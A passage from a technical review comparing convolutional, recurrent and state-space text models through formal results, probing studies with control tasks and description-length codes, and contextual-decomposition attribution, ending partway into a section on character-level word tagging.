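Gu and Dao tested the effect of input-dependent parameters with a task called Selective Copying, in which a model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore filler of varying length between them. S4, a time-invariant state-space model, scored 18.3%. When they made its parameters depend on the input, the score rose to 97.0%. The original S4 layer scored only 56.4% when placed inside Mamba's gated block, because the gates there scale the output at each position and don't change how information moves between positions. The gates in a gated CNN have the same limitation,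 so they can suppress a filter's output but can't stretch the filter over a varying number of filler words.

The result concerns particular layers in small models, and it may not extend to other time-invariant designs or to deeper models. *Geometric SSM* (2025) proposes time-invariant models for selective tasks, so S4's poor score may partly reflect its own design. Gu and colleagues proved that stacked linear recurrences, with nonlinear functions applied at each position between layers, can approximate a broad class of nonlinear dynamics as the number of layers grows without limit. They argue that LSTMs and GRUs approximate dynamics of the same class.

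### SoPa: text patterns as weighted automata

The linear case leaves out max-pooling, which Kim's CNN needs to find a phrase anywhere in a sentence. *SoPa* (Schwartz, Thomson and Smith, 2018) connects the two designs with max-pooling included. Its model, whose name is short for "soft patterns", consists of *weighted finite-state automata*. Each automaton has a few states and moves between them as it reads words. Each move has a score, and the automaton scores a stretch of text by combining the scores along a path from its start state to its end state.

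A SoPa pattern is a chain of states. From each state there are three possible moves:

- a *main-path* move, which reads a word and goes to the next state
- a *self-loop*, which reads a word and stays in the same state
- an *ε-move*, which goes to the next state without reading a word

The model learns the scores. A main-path move out of state $i$ on a word with vector $\mathbf{v}$ scores $E(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{v} + b_i)$, where $E$ is usually a sigmoid. The self-loop's score has the same form but uses its own weights. A pattern's score for a sentence is that of its best match anywhere in the sentence, and the scores of all the patterns together form the sentence vector.

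Consider a made-up pattern for a negation followed by praise. It has a start state, a middle state and an end state. The move into the middle state scores 0.9 on "not" and 0.1 on any other word, and the move into the end state scores 0.9 on "good" and 0.1 on any other word. A self-loop on the middle state scores 0.8 on every word. To keep the example small, there are no other self-loops and no ε-moves. A match can begin at any word, so the start state always has the score 1. The other two states then change as follows over "the film was not, to my mind, good", ignoring the commas:

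| Word read | Middle state | End state |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0 |
| film | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| was | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| not | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| to | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| my | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| mind | 0.46 | 0.06 |
| good | 0.37 | 0.41 |

At "not", the middle state rises to 0.90. The next three words each reduce it by a fifth, to 0.46, and "good" completes the match with $0.46 \times 0.9 \approx 0.41$. The sentence's score is the largest value in the last column, 0.41. The score for "the film was not good" would be 0.81. Without the self-loop, the longer sentence would score 0.09, the same as it would without "not".

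The two columns are the hidden state of a small RNN, since each row depends only on the current word and the row above. The RNN is restricted because scores can pass only to the same state or the next one, and only through multiplication and taking the maximum.

Schwartz and colleagues obtain a one-layer CNN from SoPa by removing the self-loops and ε-moves, dropping the sigmoid and adding scores along a path instead of multiplying them. A pattern with $d + 1$ states then matches exactly $d$ words, with the score

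$$\sum_{j=0}^{d-1} (\mathbf{w}_j \cdot \mathbf{x}_{i+j} + b_j)$$

This is the sum inside Kim's filter, and taking the best match in the sentence is max-pooling. Kim applies ReLU before pooling, but applying it afterwards gives the same result because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers. For $d = 3$, the scores of the states after the start are the partial sums $p_t$, $q_t$ and $y_t$ from the linear example, apart from the constants. The automaton and the CNN would therefore produce pooled sentence vectors that match unit for unit, but at each word the automaton also has scores for incomplete matches, which the CNN's filter outputs lack.

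At least one trained pattern used the extra flexibility, with a self-loop absorbing "most" in "funniest and most likeable book". But when Schwartz and colleagues removed self-loops and ε-moves from the version that adds scores, accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.0% on film-review sentiment and fell by half a point or less on two other tasks. The stripped-down version is equivalent to a one-layer CNN with several window sizes, yet the separately trained CNN baseline scored only 82.2% on the film reviews. Models in the same class of functions can therefore differ in accuracy, in this case perhaps because of the choice of window sizes and the tuning.

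The link to automata also covers some gated RNNs. Peng and colleagues showed that each coordinate of their simplified unit is a two-state weighted automaton, and they extended the result to several published designs whose gates depend only on nearby inputs. The link does not hold for LSTMs in general. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) describes a proof that no finite set of weighted automata can reproduce an LSTM whose gates are fully open or fully closed.

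### Dependencies outside the window

A convolutional unit in the first layer sees $k$ words. Each further layer of the same width adds $k - 1$, because its outermost inputs each extend the view at their own end. After $L$ layers the receptive field is

$$R = 1 + L(k - 1)$$

Eight layers of width 3 therefore cover $1 + 8 \times 2 = 17$ words if the stack is undilated, meaning that every filter reads adjacent positions. If the spacing between positions doubled at each layer, the same eight layers would cover 511 words.

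Suppose a CNN that sees only the current and earlier words has to predict the verb after "The keys that the old man who lives next door to my sister left on the kitchen table last night". The correct verb is "were", because the subject is "keys". At "night", the twentieth word, the 17-word window starts at "the old man", so it leaves out "keys" and contains only singular nouns. No choice of weights can make the prediction depend on whether the second word was "keys" or "key". An LSTM can in principle carry the subject's number to the verb. A ninth convolutional layer would bring "keys" into the CNN's window, so the limit depends on the network's depth.

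In *Why Self-Attention?*, Tang, Müller and colleagues (2018) measured how well translation models handle subject–verb agreement. They trained an eight-layer CNN of width 3 and an RNN on the same English–German data and checked whether each gave the correct German verb form a higher probability than the wrong one. When subject and verb were more than ten words apart, the CNN was right 84.9% of the time and the RNN 95.1%, although their overall translation quality was similar. Widening the filters to 7 raised the CNN's accuracy to 91.3%. But the CNN also did worse than the RNN when the subject was inside its receptive field, so the size of that field explains only part of the difference. The models also had access to the English sentence through attention, so the receptive field was not a strict limit.

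Max-pooling imposes a different limit, which Merrill (2019) illustrated in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* with strings of the letters a and b. A one-layer max-pooled CNN cannot accept every string with exactly one b and reject all others. If a long string has two b's far apart and far from the ends, no window contains both, so changing one b to an a leaves the same set of distinct windows and changes only how often each occurs. Max-pooling ignores how often a window occurs, so the network gives the same answer for both strings. The argument also applies to deeper stacks with a larger window, provided that they pool only at the end and have no information about position. An RNN needs to distinguish only "none so far", "one so far" and "more than one". A convolutional network that summed its filter outputs instead of taking the maximum could also count the b's, so the limit comes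 from the pooling and not the convolution.

Merrill also showed that simple RNNs and GRUs can recognise exactly the patterns that finite-state machines can, while LSTMs can also count without a fixed limit. These results assume weights so large that every gate and unit is fully on or off, and trained networks don't always behave that way. In Merrill's experiments, all three designs learned a task that requires counting. The simple RNN and the GRU failed, as the theory predicts, only when he added noise to their activations. *A Survey of Neural Networks and Formal Languages* (2020) mentions no comparable results for deep CNNs.

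### The same functions, learned differently

Emami and colleagues show how training can separate two designs that can compute the same functions. They compared a linear RNN, trained by gradient descent from random weights, with a linear convolution. As the RNN's width goes to infinity, training it becomes equivalent to training a convolution whose weights learn at different speeds. The weight on the word $j$ places back learns at a speed proportional to a factor $\rho_j$, which shrinks roughly geometrically with distance. If the recurrent weights start with a variance parameter $\nu$ and the input and output weights with variance 1, the factor is

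$$\rho_j = j\nu^{j-1} + 2\nu^j$$

With $\nu = 0.5$, this gives 2 for the current word and about 0.02 for the word ten places back. For the same error signal, the RNN adjusts its response to the distant word about 93 times more slowly than its response to the current one. An ordinary convolution that covers both words doesn't have this slowdown. Given the same data, it could learn to use a clue ten words back while the RNN still relied on recent words, even though RNNs are usually associated with long memory.

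The bias matters most when training is short or when several clues would serve equally well. Emami and colleagues bound how far each weight can move, and this bound grows with the number of training steps, so longer training can overcome the bias if the task requires the distant word. Their proof doesn't cover gated networks such as LSTMs. Whether a trained LSTM and a trained CNN rely on the same clues therefore depends on the data, the starting weights and the length of training, as well as on what the two designs can compute.

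## Evidence from shared probing tasks

Proofs can establish what CNNs and RNNs are able to compute, but finding out what trained networks encode requires experiments. Probing, one of the simplest methods, tests whether models encode the same information, one property at a time. In 2018, two groups used it to compare convolutional and recurrent text models directly.

### How a shared probe works

Suppose the property is the tense of a sentence's main verb. A researcher trains a CNN and an LSTM on some task, such as translation, and then freezes their weights. Both networks turn the same labelled sentences into vectors. The researcher trains one probe on the CNN's vectors and a second probe of the same design on the LSTM's, then compares their accuracy on sentences that neither probe has seen. The simplest probe is linear:

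$$p(y \mid \mathbf{h}) = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{W}\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the frozen vector, $y$ is the label, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $\mathbf{W}$ and $\mathbf{b}$. Many studies instead use a small multilayer perceptron (MLP) with one or two hidden layers, which can also detect properties that no single direction encodes.

Since each network has its own probe, the networks' units don't have to correspond and their vectors can differ in width. But equal accuracy doesn't show that two probes are right on the same sentences. Two probes that are each right on 90% of 10,000 sentences might make the same 1,000 errors, or they might have no errors in common and disagree on 2,000 sentences. The 2018 studies compared accuracies but did not report how often the probes agreed on individual sentences.

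### Ten tasks for three sentence encoders

Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) compared three encoders in *What you can cram into a single \$&!#\* vector*. Two were BiLSTMs with two layers of 512 units. BiLSTM-last used the last state as the sentence vector, while BiLSTM-max took the maximum of each coordinate over the sentence. The third was a gated CNN (ConvNet) with eight layers of 512 units and width-3 filters, followed by max-pooling. All three used the same 300-dimensional word vectors, kept fixed during training so that differences would come from the encoders.

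The group trained each encoder on seven tasks. Three were translation from English into French, German or Finnish, and the other four were reproducing the input, producing a parse tree, predicting the next sentence and recognizing textual entailment. They also tested untrained copies. For each of ten probing tasks, they drew sentences of 5 to 28 words from a collection of books, using 100,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing.

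Two tasks concern the surface of the sentence. One asks for its length, in six bins, and the other asks which of 1,000 mid-frequency words it contains. Three concern syntax:

- *word order*: whether someone has swapped two adjacent words
- *tree depth*: how many levels the parse tree has, from 5 to 12
- *top constituents*: which sequence of phrases makes up the sentence, out of 20 classes

Conneau and colleagues group the other five tasks as semantic, though they admit that the boundary is somewhat arbitrary. One task is to identify the tense of the main verb, and two more are to identify whether its subject and its object, respectively, are singular or plural. *Odd word* is to detect whether a random noun or verb has replaced the original, as when "ploy" becomes "spoonful". *Clause order* is to detect whether the two halves of a coordinated sentence have changed places.

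The group also tried to remove shortcuts. They sampled sentences so that tree depth would not simply follow length, and they kept the test set's target verbs and nouns out of the training set. In the odd-word task, the replacement word forms pairs with its neighbours that are about as frequent as the original pairs.

The table gives the probes' accuracy, in per cent, for the encoders trained on English–German translation and for two untrained encoders. The first column of scores comes from averaging the word vectors, without any encoder.

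| Probing task | Averaged word vectors | BiLSTM-last | BiLSTM-max | ConvNet | Untrained BiLSTM-max | Untrained ConvNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 66.6 | 83.8 | 79.9 | 89.6 | 73.3 | 90.3 |
| Word content | 91.6 | 53.1 | 56.0 | 49.0 | 88.8 | 17.1 |
| Word order | 50.8 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 72.3 | 70.6 | 62.0 |
| Tree depth | 37.1 | 42.1 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 46.2 | 30.3 |
| Top constituents | 68.1 | 81.8 | 82.2 | 81.7 | 71.8 | 47.5 |
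| Tense | 89.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 78.2 |
| Subject number | 82.1 | 89.3 | 90.9 | 91.4 | 85.8 | 72.2 |
| Object number | 79.8 | 87.3 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 81.9 | 70.9 |
| Odd word | 54.2 | 51.5 | 73.4 | 72.8 | 73.3 | 61.4 |
| Clause order | 54.8 | 71.3 | 76.2 | 75.1 | 68.3 | 59.6 |

On the eight syntactic and semantic tasks, the trained BiLSTM-max and ConvNet differ by 0.6 points on average, and by at most 1.8 (on tree depth). They differ more on the surface tasks, where the ConvNet leads by 9.7 points on sentence length and the BiLSTM leads by 7 on word content.

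Some of these near ties are less informative than others. Averaged word vectors already score 89.1% on tense, because the main verb has the same tense as most of the sentence's verbs in 95.2% of the test sentences. The corresponding share for subject number is 75.9%. On the odd-word and clause-order tasks, averaging does little better than the 50% expected from guessing, so the near ties there are better evidence that both encoders capture something beyond the words themselves.

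Pooling made a larger difference than recurrence. BiLSTM-max and BiLSTM-last differ by 6.8 points on average over the same eight tasks, and by 21.9 points on the odd-word task, where BiLSTM-last is close to guessing. Without BiLSTM-max in the comparison, BiLSTM-last's weaker performance would have looked like an effect of recurrence.

The difference in sentence-length scores may not come from convolution either. Conneau and colleagues added a positional encoding, which marks each word's position, to the ConvNet's input but not to the BiLSTMs'. Taking the maximum over these encodings could by itself reveal the sentence's length. The untrained ConvNet's score of 90.3% fits this explanation.

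The near tie found with German as the target language also did not appear with French, where BiLSTM-max led the ConvNet on all eight tasks, by 4.2 points on average. Its lead was largest on tree depth (51.7% to 44.6%) and the odd word (73.2% to 66.1%). With Finnish, the average gap was 0.8 points. Translation quality does not explain the difference between French and German, since BiLSTM-max led by about one point in both on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Conneau and colleagues report one score per encoder and no spread across seeds, so the difference may be ordinary variation between training runs. The encoders also differed in size (about 4 million parameters for the BiLSTMs and 12 million for the ConvNet) and were trained with different optimisers.

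### The architectural prior before and after training

Despite the near ties, Conneau and colleagues argued that the prior an architecture imposes strongly shapes what its sentence vectors encode, because encoders with similar scores on their training task could still differ on the probes. They also cited results from untrained encoders. A probe on the untrained BiLSTM-max identified the word in 88.8% of sentences, compared with 17.1% for the untrained ConvNet. On the eight syntactic and semantic tasks, the untrained BiLSTM-max led by an average of 13.1 points.

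Training on German translation reduced the average accuracy gap between the BiLSTM and the ConvNet from 13.1 points to 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the architectural prior dominates the result. The gap also narrowed on word content, where the BiLSTM fell from 88.8% to 56.0% and the ConvNet rose from 17.1% to 49.0%.

Results from entailment training give more support to the claim of a strong prior. BiLSTM-max scored 85.3% on entailment and the ConvNet 83.5%, yet a probe recovered word content from 87.3% of the BiLSTM's vectors and only 29.2% of the ConvNet's. The average gap on the eight other probing tasks was 5.5 points, with each encoder ahead on four. The encoders plausibly differ more after entailment training because a translation encoder has to preserve nearly everything in the sentence, while an entailment encoder can succeed with various subsets of it. The prior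 would then matter most when the training task can be solved with the widest range of representations. Huh and colleagues similarly suggest that fewer representations can meet many demands than can meet one.

The odd-word scores need particular caution. BiLSTM-max scored 73.3% without any training and 73.4% after learning to translate, so its success does not depend on having learned which words make sense together. Conneau and colleagues found that the untrained network labelled 83% of a sample of sentences as modified, though only 52% were, and they could find no clear reason for its errors. The probes may be detecting some trace of the replacement procedure. If so, the near tie between the trained encoders on this task would not show that they both capture meaning.

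### Language models compared layer by layer

Whereas Conneau and colleagues probed one vector per sentence, Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings*, probed the vector of each word at every layer of four language models. The models were a two-layer LSTM, a four-layer LSTM, a six-layer Transformer and a sixteen-layer gated CNN. Each learned to predict a word from the words before it and, with separate weights, from the words after it. Peters and colleagues aimed for models of about equal skill, and perplexity ranged from 37.5 for the four-layer LSTM to 44.5 for the gated CNN, with the Transformer at 40.7. All the models had 1,024 units per word at each layer, so width did not complicate the comparison.

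A linear probe trained on single word vectors identified parts of speech, such as noun and verb, with 97.2% to 97.4% accuracy across the models. Accuracy peaked at the first layer of the LSTM, the second of the Transformer and the third of the gated CNN.

For constituents, such as noun phrases, the probe had to classify a span of words. Peters and colleagues built its input from the vectors of the first and last words:

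$$\mathbf{s} = [\mathbf{h}_{a};\ \mathbf{h}_{b};\ \mathbf{h}_{a} \odot \mathbf{h}_{b};\ \mathbf{h}_{a} - \mathbf{h}_{b}]$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the ends of the span, semicolons join vectors end to end, and $\odot$ is multiplication coordinate by coordinate. They then assembled the predictions into a tree. The best layer of each model gave an $F_1$ score, which combines precision and recall, of nearly 80%. The same method scored 18.1% with GloVe vectors, which are the same for a word in every context.

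The third test, which used no trained probe, was coreference, or working out which noun a pronoun refers to. For each of 904 sentences, Peters and colleagues subtracted the average vector of the phrase around the pronoun from the pronoun's own vector. Among the earlier nouns that matched the pronoun in number (singular or plural), they chose the one whose vector was most similar to the result. The best layers were right 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 47% for always choosing the first noun that matched in number.

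In every model, the best layers for constituents were at or above the best layer for parts of speech, and coreference peaked at the same height or higher, near the top. Peters and colleagues concluded that models of all three designs learn a hierarchy from local syntax to longer-range relations.

This similarity in order is more informative than the part-of-speech accuracies. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) reports 96.3% accuracy for a linear probe on an untrained BiLSTM that received trained word vectors. A network therefore has to learn very little to come within about a point of the scores that Peters and colleagues report, so a tie in this narrow range provides little evidence about architecture.

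In the gated CNN, the wider windows of higher layers could produce the order on their own. If each layer has one convolution of width 4, the third layer spans 10 words in each direction and the sixteenth spans 49, so the lower layers cannot connect a pronoun with a distant noun. The LSTM and the Transformer have no such restriction, so training is a more likely source of their order. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) replaced the weights above the word layer of the recurrent model ELMo with random ones. ELMo's two upper layers then gave practically identical results on every probing task, whereas the layers of the trained ELMo gave different results.

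However, the position of coreference in the hierarchy depends on the method. Voita and Titov trained a probe to decide whether two mentions corefer, and it did better on the first layer of the trained ELMo (92.9%) than on the second (92.2%). Their probe could learn how much weight to give each coordinate, while the similarity test of Peters and colleagues weighted all coordinates equally. The shared order may therefore reflect which relations most influence the geometry of the representations at each depth, more than where the information first becomes available.

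The models differed considerably below the contextual layers. Each had a word layer that computed a vector from a word's spelling alone. Peters and colleagues tested these layers with analogies, some grammatical ("bird" is to "birds" as "goat" is to "goats") and some about meaning ("Athens" is to "Greece" as "Oslo" is to "Norway").

| Word layer of | Grammatical analogies (%) | Analogies of meaning (%) |
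|---|---|---|
| Four-layer LSTM | 74.2 | 11.5 |
| Gated CNN | 83.6 | 26.3 |
| Transformer | 87.1 | 48.8 |
| GloVe vectors, for comparison | 77.9 | 79.2 |

Peters and colleagues concluded that the word layer encodes morphology (the forms of words) and little meaning. This conclusion fits the LSTM better than the Transformer. The LSTM's word layer may also have scored low because it used a smaller version of the module that processes spelling. The gated CNN and the Transformer used the same module, so its design cannot explain the 22.5-point difference between their scores on meaning. The module is a small convolutional network in all the models, so even the LSTM model is partly convolutional.

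### Behaviour on agreement and word sense

A behavioural test measures what the whole network does, whereas a probe tests what a vector contains. After publishing their test of German verb agreement, Tang and colleagues repeated it with an RNN, a CNN and a Transformer that shared as many components as possible. The RNN and CNN now translated almost equally well (25.6 and 25.4 BLEU), but when more than ten words separated subject and verb, agreement accuracy was still 96.9% for the RNN and 85.0% for the CNN. A deeper, 15-layer CNN trained by another group reached 92.7%.

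These figures seem to conflict with the subject-number probes, where BiLSTM-max and the ConvNet were half a point apart. But the probing sentences had at most 28 words, and the accuracy covers all of them, including the many in which the subject is close to the verb or other nouns indicate its number. Conneau and colleagues also probed only the encoder, which processes the English sentence, whereas Tang and colleagues' test also requires the decoder to make a German verb agree with a subject it produced many words earlier. A convolutional encoder could encode subject number as well as a recurrent one even if a convolutional decoder often failed to apply it.

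Tang and colleagues also tested word sense, which doesn't depend on long distances in the same way. The German word "Schlange", for example, can mean a snake or a line of people. A model passes if it gives the correct English translation a higher probability than versions with the wrong sense. Over 7,200 German–English cases, the original RNN scored 84.0%, the CNN 82.3% and the Transformer 90.3%. With the common components, the scores were 88.1%, 87.2% and 89.1%. This left the RNN and the CNN less than a point apart, compared with almost 12 points on long-distance agreement. The Transformer's lead over the RNN fell from 6.3 points to 1.0, so it had come largely from components that an RNN can also use.

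### How much of the accuracy comes from the probe

Hewitt and Liang objected that if a vector preserves the whole input, a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then result from the probe's own training rather than from anything the network learned.

To measure this, they introduced *control tasks*. For part-of-speech tagging, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random tag and uses it wherever the word occurs. "Good" might always count as a preposition and "film" as an adverb. There is no linguistic pattern to find, so a probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as

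$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo's first layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, giving a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. An MLP with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. Reducing the MLP to 10 hidden units raised its selectivity to 16.6, and it still scored 97.2% on real tags. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably increase selectivity.

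Control tasks matter for architecture comparisons because networks can differ in how easily a probe identifies words. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained BiLSTM, but its selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied more on word identity in the untrained network. The near ties between encoders in Conneau and colleagues' results could hide a similar difference, since those encoders differ in how much word content they encode. Keeping the target verbs and nouns used in training out of the test set prevents the most direct form of memorisation on the tense and number tasks, but not on the others.

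Conneau and colleagues checked whether their results depended on a powerful probe. Their main figures come from an MLP on every task except word content. When they used a linear probe instead, the average gap between BiLSTM-max and the ConvNet on the eight German tasks rose from 0.6 points to 1.5. The largest gap was on clause order, where BiLSTM-max scored 73.5% and the ConvNet 70.0%. The two models therefore remain close under a simple probe, although slightly more of the ConvNet's information seems to require a nonlinear probe to extract.

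Voita and Titov proposed measuring how hard the property is to learn from the vectors, in addition to how well the probe finally does. Imagine that two people both have the vectors and one must send the other the labels in as few bits as possible. In the *online code*, the sender transmits the first $t_1$ of $n$ labels without help from a probe. Both people then train the same probe on those labels and use its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $K$ classes and blocks that end at $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_S = n$, the total length is

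$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid \mathbf{h}_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ is the probe after training on the first $t_i$ labels. A property that is easy to learn gives a short code because the probe predicts well after only a few examples.

For instance, 1,000 two-class labels might be sent in blocks of 100, 100 and 800. The first block takes 100 bits for any encoder. If a probe on encoder A gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after 100 examples and 0.95 after 200, the next two blocks take about 15 and 59 bits, for a total of 174. If the probabilities on encoder B are 0.6 and 0.8, the total is 431 bits. Given enough further examples, both probes might reach the same accuracy, and an ordinary comparison would then show no difference between the encoders.

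In Voita and Titov's experiments, code length distinguished real tags from random ones when accuracy did not. On ELMo's word layer, their MLP probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the random tags took 302 kilobits to transmit and the real ones 173. Code length also varied less between runs. Changing the random seed reversed the order of ELMo's first and second contextual layers by accuracy, but not by code length.

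The two remedies do not always rank layers the same way. Selectivity is higher on ELMo's second layer, but the code is shorter on its first (96 kilobits, compared with 115 on the second). Both groups used the same model, corpus and probing task. The choice of remedy could therefore also reverse the ranking of a CNN and an LSTM whose accuracies differ by a percentage point.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags can come only from the probe, since the representation may carry the information. The paper introduced a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would be the least selective probe in the study, contrary to the study's other evidence.

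Other researchers reject the search for restrained probes altogether. The survey *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes their argument that the most accurate probe gives the tightest estimate of how much linguistic information the vectors contain, because a probe has access only to the vectors and cannot add such information to them. This is sound if the aim is to measure the total information in a vector, but that total may reveal little when comparing a CNN with an LSTM. Two encoders that both preserve the whole sentence contain the same information about its syntax, even if only one has organised it. Researchers usually want to compare how accessible the information is, which depends on the probes they allow.

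### Labels chosen in advance and information left unused

Even a better probe cannot detect properties that nobody thought to test. The ten tasks are based on categories of English grammar, and five also depend on an automatic parser's decisions. Conneau and colleagues checked 200 test sentences per task by hand and judged the parser's labels for subject number correct in 88% of cases. Yet probes on both translation encoders matched those labels more than 90% of the time. The probes may therefore be predicting some of the parser's mistakes, though 200 sentences give only a rough estimate of its accuracy.

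Two networks could score the same on all ten tasks and still differ on a property that has no label, such as sarcasm or a quirk of the training text. Adding tasks reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), for example, tested word representations on a broader range of linguistic knowledge. Methods that compare whole layers avoid choosing labels, but their scores do not show which properties the networks share.

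A network may also contain information that it never uses. A translation model might encode sentence length because length affects many of its activations, and a probe could read it equally well whether or not the decoder used it. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review, found that 85% of 147 probing studies of Transformers reported recovering syntactic information. Behavioural studies, by contrast, showed that models clearly handle some syntactic phenomena more easily than others. Probes that nearly always succeed cannot explain why a model fails on one construction and not another. To show that a network uses the information, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

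### Probing since 2018

The encoders of 2018 are small by current standards, and the comparisons are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of those models. Most later probing has focused on Transformers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the shift from translation models, LSTMs and sentence encoders to large pretrained Transformers, especially BERT.

Later papers also used the ten tasks of Conneau and colleagues. *Modeling Recurrence for Transformer* (2019) applied them to Transformer translation models with and without an additional recurrent encoder, and reported that the recurrent encoder helped on the tree depth and top constituents tasks. This result concerns adding recurrence to attention, so it isn't direct evidence about how a CNN compares with an LSTM. *Exploiting Sentential Context for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) used the same tasks to compare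 ways of summarising a sentence within a Transformer.

The remedies from 2019 and 2020 have stayed in use longer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) built a part-of-speech control task for African languages, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) used description-length probes.

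Researchers have also used control tasks to test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's written reasoning would make the model answer correctly when inserted into another run. Earlier states succeeded more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers still did better than their controls.

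The same idea would suit a comparison of a CNN and an LSTM. The ConvNet of Conneau and colleagues encoded sentence length so well that a probe could use any remaining link between length and the property being tested. Shuffling labels among sentences of equal length, separately for each encoder, would show how much of each probe's accuracy comes from length alone.

Recent work on state-space models has again found that results depend on which vector is probed. In *Lost in State Space*, Wagh and Singh (2026) probed a frozen Mamba model with 130 million parameters. On sentiment, the probe scored 84.4% using the model's outputs averaged over the sentence and 79.0% using its raw final state, with a single seed each. On judging whether sentences are grammatical, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.253 with the correct labels when it used the averaged outputs. With the final state, the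 correlation was exactly zero for all three seeds because the probe assigned every sentence to the larger class.

Wagh and Singh attribute the failure to the final states pointing in almost the same direction for every sentence, which gives the probe an effectively constant input. But the sentiment probe did much better than guessing with the same kind of state, so the states must differ in some usable way. The zero score may therefore reflect how the probe read the states more than what they contain. It also doesn't count against recurrent networks in general, because Mamba's raw state is closer to an LSTM's internal memory than to the output state that BiLSTM-last supplies, and Wagh and Singh took it before the learned projection that the rest of the model relies on.

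## Evidence from tracing decisions back to the input

*Attribution* scores each part of the input by how much it raised or lowered the network's output for a chosen label. It starts from the network's decision, whereas a probe can find information in a vector that the network never uses. Because the scores are assigned to characters or words, which are the same for every network, researchers can compare a CNN with an LSTM without pairing their units, positions or layers. In 2018 one group made this comparison for networks that read words letter by letter. Other groups have separately worked out how CNNs and RNNs judge the sentiment of reviews.

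### Contextual decomposition, step by step

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, introduced an attribution method for LSTMs called *contextual decomposition*. Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, extended it to CNNs. The researcher picks a set $S$ of input positions, such as a single letter, and splits every value $z$ inside the network into two parts:

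$$z = \beta + \gamma$$

Here $\beta$ is the part that comes from $S$ alone, and $\gamma$ is everything else, including effects that $S$ produces jointly with other positions.

In the Spanish adjective "económicas" ("economic"), the a marks the feminine and the s marks the plural. To measure how much the a contributes to the label "feminine", let $S$ contain only the position of the a. Suppose a CNN has a width-3 filter whose output is largest on the last window (a, s and an end-of-word marker). The numbers that follow are invented.

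The convolution is a sum with one term per character, so it splits exactly. If the *a* adds 2, the *s* and the end marker add 0.5 each, and the filter's constant $b$ is −1, then $\beta = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and the total is $\beta + \gamma + b = 2$.

ReLU is harder to split, because the credit each term gets depends on the order in which one adds the terms. The method therefore averages over all orders:

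$$L(y_k) = \text{average over orders of } \left[ f(\text{sum up to and including } y_k) - f(\text{sum before } y_k) \right]$$

where $f$ is ReLU and the terms $y$ are $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $b$. In five of the six orders, adding $\beta$ raises the output by 2. In the order $b$, $\beta$, $\gamma$, it takes the sum from −1 to 1, which ReLU turns into a rise of only 1. The average is $11/6 \approx 1.83$. The same calculation gives 0.83 for $\gamma$ and −0.67 for $b$, and Godin and colleagues put these together as the new $\gamma$, here 0.17. The two parts still add up to 2.

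Max-pooling selects the window with the largest total and carries forward that window's two parts, here 1.83 and 0.17. It does not take the maximum of each part separately.

The last layer multiplies each pooled value by a weight for each label. If this filter's weight for "feminine" is 1.5, the letter a contributes 2.75 to the label's score through this filter and everything else contributes 0.25. With only the s in $S$, the same steps give about 0.6. A letter's full score is the sum of its contributions through all filters. In Godin and colleagues' trained network, the a contributed most to "feminine" and the s most to "plural".

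An LSTM needs an extra rule for dividing products because its gates multiply values. For example, if an input gate's value is 0.6 from $S$ plus 0.2 from the rest, and the candidate content is 0.5 from $S$ plus 0.3 from the rest, their product is 0.64. Only $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$ goes to $\beta$, and the other three products, totaling 0.34, go to $\gamma$. Murdoch and colleagues left the output gate whole because splitting it didn't improve their results. Letters outside $S$ can therefore still scale the score of $S$ through that gate, which has no equivalent in the CNN.

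### Word endings in Finnish, Spanish and Swedish

Godin and colleagues trained a CNN and a BiLSTM to label isolated words for grammatical properties such as tense, gender and number. The CNN had 525 filters, from one to six characters wide, followed by max-pooling. The BiLSTM had 100 units in each direction and used the final state from both directions. Below the last layer, the CNN had about 114,000 weights and the BiLSTM about 120,000, so size is unlikely to explain a difference between the networks, but pooling could.

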